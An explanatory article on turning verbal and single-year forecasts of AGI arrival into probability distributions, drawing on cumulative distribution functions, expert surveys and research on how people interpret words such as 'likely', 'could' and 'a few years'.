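# Turning verbal and single-date claims about AGI into probability distributions

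## What does a claim about the date of AGI say, and what must a forecast contain?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do nearly all of the intellectual work people do. Definitions vary, and some writers prefer other names for roughly the same thing, such as "powerful AI" or "high-level machine intelligence". Company executives, researchers and professional forecasters give opinions on when such a system will arrive. Some attach probabilities to particular dates. Others say that AGI is "a few years away" or "likely by 2030", or just name a year.

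Comparing or averaging these opinions requires a common scale, and the natural one is probability. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts them on this scale. In the text, leaders of AI companies expect AGI in two to five years. In the summary table, which also includes surveys and forecasting groups, the same leaders appear with a 25% chance of AGI by 2026. The article gives no rule for converting the range into that probability. The conversion may be reasonable, since two years from January 2025 is roughly the end of 2026 and the author may have treated the near end of the range as the 25% point. But going by the article's account of what the executives said, the author supplied the 25% figure.

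### What a complete forecast looks like

Call the date of arrival T. A complete forecast gives, for every date t, the probability that AGI has arrived by then:

F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

Statisticians call F the cumulative distribution function. It can never fall as t moves later, because an AGI that has arrived by 2035 has also arrived by 2040. F may rise to 100%, or it may level off below that, in which case the difference is the probability that AGI never arrives.

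Suppose that a forecaster gives these figures in December 2026:

| By the end of | 2030 | 2034 | 2037 | 2040 | 2060 | 2100 | any later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(t) | 10% | 28% | 40% | 50% | 72% | 80% | 80% |

A percentile is the date by which F reaches a given probability. Here the 10th percentile is the end of 2030, and the 50th, or median, is the end of 2040. There is no 90th percentile because the forecaster gives a 20% probability that AGI never arrives, so F never exceeds 80%. The mode is the most likely year. If the forecaster's yearly probabilities peak at 6% in 2034, the mode is 2034, even though the probability of arrival by the end of that year is only 28%.

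Real forecasts can look much like this. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes the probability distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode is 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, the 10th percentile is 2027, and the 90th is some point after 2050. If someone asked Kokotajlo for a single year, he could honestly answer 2028 or 2030.

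The possibility of never needs some care. Medical statisticians meet it when they study relapse, because a cured patient never relapses. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) splits such cases into two groups, and in terms of F the split is

F(t) = p · G(t)

where p is the probability that the event ever happens and G(t) is the curve for the cases in which it does. In the example p is 80%, so G reaches 50% when F reaches 40%, at the end of 2037. Someone who says "2037, assuming it happens at all" and someone who says "2040" may therefore hold exactly the same view.

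### Why the average date breaks down

The mean is the average arrival date, with each date weighted by its probability. It seems the obvious one-number summary, and it fails as soon as "never" has any probability. Vila, Nakano and Dorea (2026), in *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals*, treat "never" as an arrival date of infinity, and an average that gives 20% weight to infinity is infinite. One can also see this from the formula for the average wait, which is the area under the curve 1 − F:

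average wait = ∫₀^∞ (1 − F(u)) du

Here u counts years from the day of the forecast. With a 20% probability of never, 1 − F is always at least 0.2. The first hundred years then add at least 20 years to the average, the first ten thousand add at least 2,000, and the total grows without limit, so the average is infinite. If "never" is not counted as a date, the unconditional mean is undefined. *Classification of chains and states*, a set of Cambridge lecture notes on random processes, also states that certain arrival is necessary for a finite mean waiting time but does not guarantee one.

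Some other averages are finite, but they measure something different. One covers only the cases in which AGI arrives. Another is the restricted mean, which *Reduction Techniques for Survival Analysis* (2025) defines as the average of the waiting time or a chosen cut-off, whichever is smaller. With linear interpolation between the dates in the example, a cut-off at the end of 2100 gives an average wait of about 28 years, or a date of early 2055. With the same probabilities, a cut-off at the end of 2200 gives early 2075.

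Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, met a version of this problem when they combined answers from 170 respondents. They asked for the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and let people choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never". Seven people ticked "never" for the 50% year and 28 for the 90% year, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the averages. Even without them, the mean of the 50% years was 2081 and the median was 2040, because a few very late answers raised the mean and no answer could be early enough to offset them. These are averages across people, whereas F belongs to one person, but the arithmetic is the same. Counting even one "never" as infinity would have made the mean infinite, while counting all seven would have moved the median only a few places along the sorted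 list of answers.

So it matters which summary a writer reports, and writers are not always careful about this. 80,000 Hours reports that AGI forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 50 years away to five. A caption gives this as a fall in the "mean", but the text gives the 50 years as a "median". Percentiles are safer than the mean because, for example, the median exists whenever F reaches 50%, whatever happens afterwards.

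### The parts of a claim

To place a claim on this curve, a reader needs to know the event, the date or duration, the probability, any condition, and the day the speaker made the claim. Without that day, a duration such as "in five years" cannot be converted to a date. The day also matters because forecasts change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that the year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

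Conditions are the easiest part to lose. Both Grace and colleagues and Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". Their results are therefore curves for a world without such a disruption. To get back to F one needs the probability q that the condition C holds, and a view about what happens if it does not:

F(t) = q · F(t given C) + (1 − q) · F(t given not C)

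If q is 90%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 2023 survey's 50% by 2047 puts F(2047) between 45% and 55%, depending on the probability of AGI by 2047 in the disrupted worlds. The range narrows as the condition becomes more likely.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a nearly complete forecast, based on a survey from April and May 2026. The event is that more than half of the institute's panelists agree that AGI exists, under a written definition that covers both performance and cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. The remaining 20% includes arrival after 2100 as well as no arrival at all. Assuming it happens before 2100, the experts' median probabilities were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives unconditional probabilities of about 20%, 40%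 and 60%, so the chance of AGI by the headline year of 2050 is about 40%, and the unconditional median falls between 2050 and 2065. These results are approximate because each input is a median across experts, and the product of two medians may not match any expert's opinion.

Remarks by company leaders are often much less complete. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that if the scaling laws continue "for only a year or two longer", "we are likely to get" powerful AI. The scaling laws are the observed pattern that AI systems gain general ability as their developers use more computing power. Amodei has a definite event in mind, which he describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, with the computer tools of a person working remotely. His sentence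 also has a condition and a loose duration. But "likely" is not a number, and he gives no probability that the scaling laws will continue. At best, the sentence limits the chance of arrival by 2027 or 2028 given that they do, which leaves F itself open.

At Davos earlier in 2026, a moderator asked Amodei whether he stood by his forecast of a Nobel-level model by 2026 or 2027. He replied that he did not think the forecast would turn out to be far off. According to the World Economic Forum's automated transcript, which may contain errors, he then said that it was easy to see how "this could take a few years" and very hard to see how it could take longer. He gave no probability, and it is unclear which event he meant. He had just been discussing how quickly AI systems might speed up the development of their own successors, so "this" could be that process or the Nobel-level model at the end of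 it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came closer to a usable forecast in the same session. The moderator recalled that Hassabis had given a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive capabilities by the end of the decade, and Hassabis replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline". Together these statements give an event, a date and a probability, although the moderator supplied the number. It is still unclear whether the decade ends in 2029 or 2030, and how far "same kind of" allows his current estimate to differ from the earlier one.

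### The kinds of claim and what they fix

A verbal probability with a date, such as "likely by 2030", puts F(2030) within the range that "likely" covers, but people disagree about that range. A vague duration, such as "soon", gives no exact date and usually no probability. A point date, such as "2029", gives no probability, and the speaker might mean the mode, the median or the year by which they feel nearly sure. A range, such as "between 2030 and 2035", suggests that much of the probability lies between the two dates, but the speaker could mean 50% or 95%. A one-sided bound limits F at one date, either from above ("not before 2040") or from below ("by 2035 at the latest"). Only a set of percentiles explicitly gives points on the curve.

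The following five claims are invented. Five people make them in December 2026, all about the same well-defined AGI and without conditions. "By 2040" on its own means by the end of 2040.

| Invented claim | Kind | What it literally fixes |
|---|---|---|
| A: "AGI within a few years." | Vague duration | No number; as a flat assertion, F reaches 100% at some unnamed date |
| B: "My median is 2032." | One percentile | F reaches 50% during 2032 |
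| C: "It could arrive as early as 2028." | Verbal probability with a date | F(2028) is above zero |
| D: "10% by the end of 2030, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075." | Set of percentiles | F(2030) = 10%, F(2040) = 50%, F(2075) = 90% |
| E: "I don't expect it before 2040." | One-sided bound | F(2039) is below 50%, if "expect" means "think more likely than not" |

Because F cannot fall, fixing its value at one date also limits its values at other dates. Under D, F(2035) must lie between 10% and 50%, and the probability that AGI never comes is at most 10%. Under B, F could be anywhere from 0 to 50% before 2032 and from 50% to 100% afterwards, so the speaker may give up to a 50% chance that AGI never comes. E sets no lower limit, so a person who thinks AGI is impossible could sincerely say it. C is weaker still, ruling out only a zero chance by the end of 2028.

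The person behind D could also say both C and E, even though those two claims sound opposed, because a 5% chance by 2028 and a 48% chance by 2039 both fit D's figures. Ord suspects that a substantial amount of the disagreement about AGI dates comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. B and D do conflict, unless D's curve stays flat at 50% from 2032 to 2040, which would be a very odd belief.

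### From claim to curve

Someone who wants a full distribution from any of these claims has to go through up to five steps, in this order.

1. Read the claim. Settle the event, the dates and any condition, and decide what chance a word like "could" expresses.
2. Code it, which means assigning a number or a numerical limit by a stated rule. A rule might turn C into "F(2028) is at least 5%".
3. Fit a curve, by choosing a family of shapes for F(t) and taking one that passes through the coded points or close to them.
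4. Set the width, the distance between the early and late percentiles, wherever the claim does not supply it.
5. Pool the curves of several people into one, if the aim is a group forecast.

The claims differ greatly in how much work they require from the converter. D needs almost no reading or coding, and its three points already determine most of the distribution's width. B is just as easy to read and code, but it gives only a median, 2032, so the 10th percentile could be 2028 or 2031 and the 90th could be 2036 or 2090. With A, the converter has to supply the date, the probability and the width.

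## How do people read words such as “likely”, “possible” and “could”?

Anyone who converts "AGI is likely by 2030" into a probability distribution has to decide which values of F(2030) "likely" allows. Intelligence agencies and psychologists have studied such words for about sixty years, mostly by asking people to put numbers on them. People agree fairly well on "likely" but poorly on "possible" and "could". Most of these experiments measure how readers interpret the words, whereas someone converting a claim wants to know what the speaker believed.

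### A "serious possibility" of attack

In March 1951, a CIA board wrote in an intelligence estimate that there was a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union's allies would attack Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, a member of the board, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the official and his staff had assumed. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

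Kent and a colleague responded with a chart that matched words to probabilities. They abandoned a first version with eleven phrases because its distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. The second version had five levels: "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). Kent counted "likely" as a synonym of "probable", so on his chart "likely by 2030" means that F(2030) is between 63% and 87%.

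He deliberately gave "possible" no number. He wanted analysts to use it only for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they could not estimate, and he grouped "could", "may" and "might" with it. He wrote that it is possible for any horse in a ten-horse race to win, even the one with three legs. He admitted that ordinary speakers also use "possible" for a lowish chance, under 40, 30 or 20%. Under his rule, "AGI could arrive by 2028" excludes only probabilities of 0 and 100%. In the everyday sense, it would also put F(2028) below about 40%.

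*Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter written for intelligence analysts, describes an early test of 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. The officers read sentences that differed only in the probability phrase and gave the percentage they would attribute to each. They largely agreed about "better than even" and disagreed widely about the other phrases. Although they knew Kent's ranges, their answers often fell outside them. The test shows that the problem exists, but 23 people are too few to measure it well.

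The same chapter describes an analyst who wrote that a cease-fire "could be broken within a week". When later asked for a number, he said he had meant about 30%, while a colleague who had helped him prepare the article said about 80%. Both had thought they agreed. Like "AGI could arrive by 2028", the analyst's sentence combines an event, a deadline and the word "could".

Around the time of Kent's article, Wark reported a much larger survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. For each of 41 expressions, respondents chose a probability from 0 to 100% in steps of ten or marked the question "not applicable". Wark defined consensus as at least 70% of respondents choosing a probability within 10 points of the most common answer. "Likely" met this standard, with 83% of analysts within 10 points of the most common answer, which was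 70%. The most common answer for "could" was 50%, but only 60% of analysts were within 10 points of it. For "possibly", only 53% were within 10 points of the most common answer.

The 50% for "possibly" is also less informative than it looks. When someone marked a range, Wark recorded its midpoint, so a range of 10 to 90% for "possible" went into the table as 50%. Anyone who uses this survey to convert "possible" to an even chance would be treating some respondents' refusal to commit to a number as a forecast of 50%.

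The survey included "expect" and "believe", verbs people use in claims such as "I expect AGI by 2030". The most common answer for "expect" was 80%, and 64% of analysts answered within 10 points of that. For "believe", the most common answer was 70%, and 55% of analysts were within 10 points. The earlier coding of claim E, which read "expect" as "think more likely than not", is therefore cautious, because many of Wark's analysts would have read it more strongly.

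### From a word to a graded range

One person will accept several numbers for "likely", so a single number leaves out part of what they mean. Someone may find that 75% fits the word perfectly, 65% fairly well and 55% hardly at all. *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) described this with a membership function, μ(p), which is 0 if the word does not cover the probability p at all, 1 if it definitely does, and in between if p fits to some degree. To find the values, the researchers ask a person how well the word describes a given probability, then repeat the question for other probabilities and words.

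Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, used a quicker version that needs only three numbers from each person.

1. Ask for the lowest, best and highest probability that the word could mean.
2. Set μ to 1 at the best estimate and 0 at the two ends, and join them with straight lines, which gives a triangle.
3. Average the triangles of all participants, at every fifth percentage point.
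4. Repeat this for the neighbouring phrases. The boundary between "likely" and "very likely" is the probability at which their two average curves cross.

For "likely", one invented reader, Ann, answers 60, 75 and 90%, and another, Ben, answers 50, 65 and 80%. Ann's function is μ(p) = (p − 60)/15 between 60 and 75%, with p in percent, and then falls at the same rate to 0 at 90%.

| Probability | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% |
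|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Ben | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The average is flat from 65 to 75%, although both readers have a clear favourite. Two people who each thought all values in that range fitted equally well could produce the same plateau. So the averaged curve mixes disagreement between people with each person's vagueness, and separating the two requires the individual answers.

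Membership values are also not probabilities. A value of 0.67 at 70% means that 70% fits "likely" fairly well, not that there is a 67% chance the speaker had 70% in mind. The values do not add up to 1. A converter can rescale the curve so that they do, but this assumes that every value of F(2030) was equally plausible before the speaker said anything.

### Why readings differ

Some of the spread comes from lasting differences between people. *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases* (Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox, 1987) measured how well each person thought a phrase described different probabilities, using both direct ratings and pair comparisons. Each person's reading of a phrase stayed stable over time, but different people's readings of the same phrase differed substantially. Asking everyone to think harder would therefore not remove the disagreement.

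The largest open dataset on how people read these words comes from an online quiz by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski. Participants first saw ten pairs of phrases and chose the one in each pair that conveyed a higher probability. They then gave a number from 0 to 100% for each of 19 phrases in random order (Kucharski, *CAPphrase*). Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, summarised the answers of 5,174 people. The percentiles below are percentiles of those answers, not of AGI arrival dates.

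| Phrase | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Could happen | 15% | 40% | 60% |
| Realistic possibility | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| Likely | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| Highly likely | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Will happen | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The sample is large but not representative. Participants chose to take the quiz, most were native English speakers, and many were highly educated. Far more came from Britain and the United States than from other countries. Thimons kept extreme answers that Kucharski's own analysis removes, such as those from people who seem to have misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely", but this should have little effect on the middle 80% of answers. In Kucharski, *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, more than half of the estimates are multiples of 10 and almost a third end in 5, so a difference between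 70% and 75% may only reflect rounding.

*How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), which an AI model wrote without human supervision, uses the same data to compare each participant's pairwise choices with their own numerical ratings. When someone's ratings of two phrases differed by less than five points, their choice contradicted the ratings about 27% of the time. When the gap was more than 40 points, this happened about 1% of the time. If these figures hold up, individual people do not have an exact number in mind for each phrase, and a difference of a few points means little.

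Context also changes how people read these words, and this is the most awkward source of spread for AGI claims. In one experiment, students read matched forecasts that differed only in how common the event was. They assigned higher numbers to the same words when the event was more common. The effect was strong for neutral words such as "possible" and for high-probability words, and much weaker for words such as "rarely". The students' answers looked like some kind of average of the word's meaning and the event's base rate (how often such events happen).

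AGI has no agreed base rate, so a reader will probably fall back on a personal forecast. Suppose two coders both take "possible" to mean 40% in the abstract, and each averages that figure with their own forecast. A coder who thinks AGI by 2030 has a 10% chance will read "possible by 2030" as 25%, and one who thinks it has a 70% chance will read it as 55%. The equal weights are invented, but the mechanism is the one in the experiment. Part of the forecast attributed to the speaker would then be the coder's own. Wintle and colleagues report a similar pattern among readers of climate reports, whose interpretations of probability words correlated with their ideology and beliefs about climate change.

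The severity of an outcome can also affect the probability readers assign to a phrase. Wintle and colleagues cite studies in which readers interpreted a phrase differently when the outcome was, for example, infection rather than death. Someone who expects AGI to be a catastrophe may therefore read "possible by 2030" differently from someone who expects a useful product, though applying the medical results to AGI is a guess.

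These effects are not always large. When Wark put some of his expressions into sentences from real intelligence documents, the most common answers stayed within 10 points of those for the bare words. This is weak evidence against abandoning general translations, because he used only one sentence for each expression and could not rule out the influence of what respondents knew about the subject. A coder can limit the problem by fixing a number or range for each word before reading any claims, but this rule will sometimes override context that changed the speaker's meaning.

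### "Could" and the extreme outcome

In the studies described so far, participants were given a word and asked for a probability. The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen and his colleagues have also given participants a set of outcomes and asked which one a word describes. In a typical task, participants see a graph of how long a set of computer batteries lasted and complete the sentence "It is possible that the battery will last for ... hours." They tend to pick a value near the top of the range, with a probability of about 5–10%. Yet people who translate "possible" directly into a number typically choose something near 50%.

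Speakers often use "can", "could" and "possible" for the most extreme outcome that they take seriously, a pattern called the extremity effect. For an early arrival date, the extreme is the early end of the speaker's range, so "AGI could arrive by 2028" would place 2028 near their 5th or 10th percentile, and their median might be ten or more years later. Someone who used the quiz's median for "could happen" would instead set F(2028) at 40%, which suggests a median soon after 2028.

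The extremity reading is often the better one. Suppose someone says both "AGI could arrive by 2028" and "it could take until 2050". Coding both at 40% gives a 40% chance of arrival by 2028 and a 40% chance of no arrival before 2050. That leaves only 20% for the 21 years in between, as if the speaker thought AGI would come either almost at once or very late. Coding each at 5–10% puts 80–90% of the probability between the two dates, which is much closer to what people normally mean by such statements.

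The battery task is an imperfect model for AGI claims, however, because its participants saw the whole distribution, and nobody has a graph of AGI arrival dates. Speakers also use "could" simply to be careful. The analyst who wrote that the cease-fire "could be broken within a week" meant 30%, well above the range in the battery task and somewhat below the typical answer in the quiz. The words around "could" may help show what a speaker means, since "could arrive as early as 2028" points to the early end more clearly than "could well arrive by 2028".

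Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *What is a “likely” amount?*, found that people call the modal value "likely" even when its probability is low. They may do the same with dates. The example forecaster in the first section had a mode of 2034 but gave only a 28% chance of arrival by the end of that year, and might naturally say that AGI will "likely arrive in 2034". If a journalist then writes "likely by 2034", someone converting the claim using the usual meaning of "likely" will set F(2034) at about 75%, when the forecaster believes 28%.

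### "Possible" and "uncertain"

Two phrases can stand for the same probability but leave very different impressions. "It is possible that AGI will arrive by 2030" draws attention to the arrival and the reasons to expect it, while "It is uncertain whether AGI will arrive by 2030" draws attention to the chance that it will not. Psychologists call this directionality. Wintle and colleagues recount an experiment in which a medical treatment was described either as having "some possibility" of being effective or as being of "quite uncertain" effectiveness. Almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment under the first description, although a control group had assigned the same probabilities to both phrases.

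Speakers may choose how to describe a probability based on what they think their audience already believes. A researcher who gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance could tell a room of doubters that it is "possible" and a room of enthusiasts that it is "uncertain". If someone compiling a dataset codes the first remark as optimistic and the second as sceptical, the dataset will record two opposing views, even though the researcher's estimate was 40% both times.

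Negative words are also harder to convert than their positive counterparts. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of people's best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". Converting "AGI is unlikely by 2030" requires data on "unlikely" itself, because subtracting the figure for "likely" from 100% can give the wrong figure. *Empirical Scaling of Common Numerical Probabilities Verbal Phrases* (1967), which used 188 people and 41 phrases, gives 79% for "quite likely" and 11% for "quite unlikely", whereas subtraction would give 21%.

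### What readers do with official scales

Kent never persuaded his colleagues to print the chart in their reports, but several institutions later adopted scales of their own. Wintle and colleagues describe the American intelligence standard, ICD 203, and the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. Kucharski gives the official British meaning of "realistic possibility", and *How likely is 'likely'?* gives the British range for "likely". Here they are next to the survey results.

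| Scale or survey | "Likely" | "Possible" or "could" |
|---|---|---|
| Kent's chart | 63–87% | No number |
| US intelligence (ICD 203) | 55–80% | No entry |
| UK intelligence | 55–75% | "Realistic possibility": 40–50% |
| IPCC | Above 66% | No entry |
| Wark's analysts, most common answer ± 10 points | 60–80% | "Could": 40–60%, without a consensus |
| Quiz, middle 80% of answers | 60–85% | "Could happen": 15–60% |

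The official ranges for "likely" overlap considerably with each other and with what people say the word means. But the British definition of "realistic possibility" matches quiz answers poorly. It spans 10 percentage points, while the middle 80% of answers span 55, and the median answer of 60% falls outside it.

A scale can only help if readers use it. David Budescu and colleagues tested this with eight sentences from IPCC reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One group had a link to the official table, and another saw the official range in brackets next to the phrase. Wintle and colleagues report that readers' ranges overlapped with the official ones by an average of 18.5% with the link and 33.6% with the brackets. Readers given the link opened the table only about one time in eight. A 2014 study by Budescu and colleagues, with samples from 24 countries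 and in 17 languages, also found that printing the numbers beside the words improved agreement.

The overlapping ranges in the IPCC scale may have added to the misunderstanding. "Likely" officially means anything above 66%, including 95%, but a reader could reasonably think it stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins. In one of the Budescu studies, the average best estimate for "likely" was only 54%, even though two thirds of the participants had access to the official meanings.

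Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test on the American scale, whose ranges do not overlap. They recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Everyone read the same eight sentences from US intelligence reports and gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the report's writers intended. One group saw only the words. The other three groups had, respectively, a link to the official table, a box that appeared when they moved the mouse over the phrase, and the official range in brackets.

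The score was the overlap between a reader's range and the official range, divided by the total range the two covered. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the two overlapped on 10 of the 19 percentage points they covered, for a score of 53%.

| What readers saw | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
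| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Mouse-over box | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The overlap score is strict. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 70–75% is within the official 55–80% but scores only 20%, because the official range is wider. The last column is a fairer measure of how often readers understood the intended meaning. Even so, nearly one in five best estimates fell outside a range that the reader had just seen in the sentence. The link and the mouse-over box helped little, partly because fewer than half of the people who had them used them.

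Writers can build a scale from what readers already understand by the words, instead of teaching them a new one. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, did this in both fields, and people understood the resulting scales better than the ones used by the IPCC and by American and British intelligence. For climate reports, Ho and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 100% into four non-overlapping intervals and gave each a phrase.

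This is a reason to interpret AGI claims using data on ordinary usage rather than the official scales. ICD 203 defines what American intelligence analysts should mean by "likely", but a company executive giving an interview hasn't agreed to use that definition. If the speaker can still be reached, the experiments suggest the simpler remedy of asking for a number.

### Converting "likely by 2030"

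Suppose someone says in December 2026 that AGI is "likely by 2030", with the event and the deadline understood as in the invented claims earlier. The converter has only this sentence and uses the quiz data as Thimons reports them. This assumes that the speaker uses "likely" roughly as the quiz participants understood it.

| Reading of "likely" | F(2030) | Left for later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Low (10th percentile of respondents) | 60% | 40% |
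| Middle (median) | 75% | 25% |
| High (90th percentile) | 85% | 15% |

All three readings put the speaker's median before the end of 2030, so that conclusion is fairly safe. The chance that AGI arrives later or never is much less settled, since it is 40% under the low reading and 15% under the high one. The range from 60 to 85% expresses doubt about which probability the speaker had in mind. If the speaker named a figure, the range would shrink to a point, but the arrival of AGI would be as uncertain as before.

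If the next step needs a single value, the mean of the answers, 72.6%, is the natural choice because it gives every respondent's reading the same weight. Many participants rounded to the nearest 5 or 10, so the data can't support anything more precise than "a little over 70%".

Quiz participants also started with a word and chose a number, whereas a speaker starts with a belief and chooses a word. A speaker at 85% could have said "very likely", and one at 60% could have said "more likely than not". The speaker used neither phrase, which is a reason to think the true figure is closer to the middle of the range, but the quiz cannot show how much closer.

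The estimate also depends on the dataset. Wintle and colleagues' participants gave "likely" an average of 73% in intelligence sentences and 75% on its own, almost the same as in the quiz. If we use the 54% from the IPCC readers instead, the speaker thinks AGI by 2030 is only slightly more likely than not. Those readers were judging climate forecasts, and the layout of the IPCC scale may have confused some of them, so the higher figures seem a better default. But none of these samples consisted of people who forecast AGI, and the gap between 54% and 75% is almost as wide as the whole range in the table.

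This limits what a comparison between speakers can show. If a second speaker says "60% by 2030", the two may hold the same view, but a dataset that records the first speaker's wording as 75% will show a 15-point disagreement that the conversion created.

The same procedure gives 15, 40 and 60% for "AGI could arrive by 2030". The extremity effect adds readings of 5 or 10%, so F(2030) could be anywhere from 5 to 60%, and the speaker's median could be before or after 2030. For a claim like this, recording a lower limit, such as "F(2030) is at least 5%", is easier to defend than recording any single number.

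## How long is “a few years”, “soon” or “within a decade”?

The invented claim A, "AGI within a few years", needs a date before it can be given a probability, and that date depends on how many years "a few" means. There is less research on this than on "likely" and "possible". Linguists have asked people how many objects "a few" means, and recent models of vague time words deal with the past. Anyone converting the claim has to borrow figures from this work and hope they apply to forecasts.

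### "A couple", "a few" and "several"

Katzir and Ariel (2023), in *A few or several?*, showed 93 American adults sentences in the style of product reviews, such as one about a laptop that arrived with "a few" or "several" dents. Participants typed in how many dents, missing pages or other defects they thought there were. The average answer was 3.71 for "a few" (standard deviation 1.95) and 5.47 for "several" (standard deviation 3.46).

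If people count years as they count dents, a speaker at the end of December 2026 would mean roughly the following.

| Phrase | One standard deviation below | Average | One standard deviation above |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In a few years" | October 2028 | September 2030 | August 2032 |
| "In several years" | January 2029 | June 2032 | December 2035 |

The two ranges overlap by more than three and a half years, so the choice of word is weak evidence about the date. The average for "several" is probably higher than the typical answer. Few people would take "several dents" to mean one, so a spread that large must come mostly from some very high answers.

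It is an open question whether "a few" covers the same numbers for years as for dents. Schöller and Franke (2015) point out that a man with "many children" probably has four to seven, while a basketball team with "many points" probably has 100 or more, and that "few" varies in the same way. Katzir and Ariel note that "a few people" can describe the voters for a minor candidate in an American election. A historian and a product manager may therefore mean different lengths of time by "a few years".

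The speaker's purpose can also affect the choice of word. Katzir and Ariel's participants thought customers were less satisfied when a review mentioned "several" defects than when it mentioned "a few", even after controlling for how many defects each participant had imagined. "Several" gives the quantity more weight in an argument. If two people both have four years in mind, the one who thinks governments still have time to prepare might say that AGI is "several years away", while the one who wants them to hurry might say "a few years".

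The evidence for what "a couple" means is only anecdotal. Language Hat's blog discussion *How Many Is a Couple?* quotes a dictionary that gives "a few; several" as an informal meaning, with "a couple of days" as the example. Two commenters put the range at two to four. On that reading, "a couple of years" from the end of 2026 means between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030.

### "Soon" and "recently"

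"Soon" is harder because it contains no number, and its length depends on the event. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) measures this dependence for four expressions about the past: "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago". Its survey covered six events, from brushing teeth to marriage, with 100 English speakers for each. For example, participants read that Tom's birthday was one day ago and rated how well "Tom had his birthday recently" applied.

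The model has two steps.

1. Compare the time since the event, t, with a time scale for that kind of event, σ. The result is a number x, which is 0.5 if the event has only just happened and approaches 1 as it recedes into the past: x = ½ · [1 + erf(t / (σ√2))], where erf is a standard S-shaped function.
2. Compare x with the value m that is typical of the word, allowing for a tolerance s: fit = exp(−½ · ((x − m)/s)²). A fit of 1 means that the word applies perfectly.

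Each word keeps the same m and s for every event, and only σ changes. Kenneweg and colleagues estimate an m of 0.45 and an s of 0.09 for "recently". With these values, the fit drops to one half when t is about 14% of σ. For brushing teeth, σ is about 16 hours, so the fit reaches one half after about two hours. For a birthday it takes about a month, and for a marriage about seven and a half months. The longest of these times is about 2,500 times the shortest.

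The model's average error is 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as for an alternative that fits a separate curve to each of the 24 word-event pairs. Part of this error comes from disagreement between participants, because Kenneweg and colleagues compared the predictions with every individual rating.

To apply the model to "AGI is coming soon", a converter would need an m and an s for "soon" and a σ for AGI, none of which the survey provides. One could assume that "soon" mirrors "recently", but the survey did not test that, and *TRAVELER* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning about time, describes vague time adverbials as relatively underexplored. The σ is the bigger problem. Kenneweg and colleagues think it depends mostly on how long an event lasts and how often it happens, and AGI has no past occurrences from which to estimate either. "Soon" may mean next year to someone who thinks of AGI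 as a product launch and thirty years to someone who compares it with the Industrial Revolution. The safest way to code "soon" is to record no date unless the speaker gives one elsewhere.

### "Within ten years"

If someone says in December 2026 that AGI will arrive "within ten years", the statement is true even if AGI arrives in 2027. But a listener will probably infer a later date, because a speaker who was sure of 2027 would have no reason to mention ten years.

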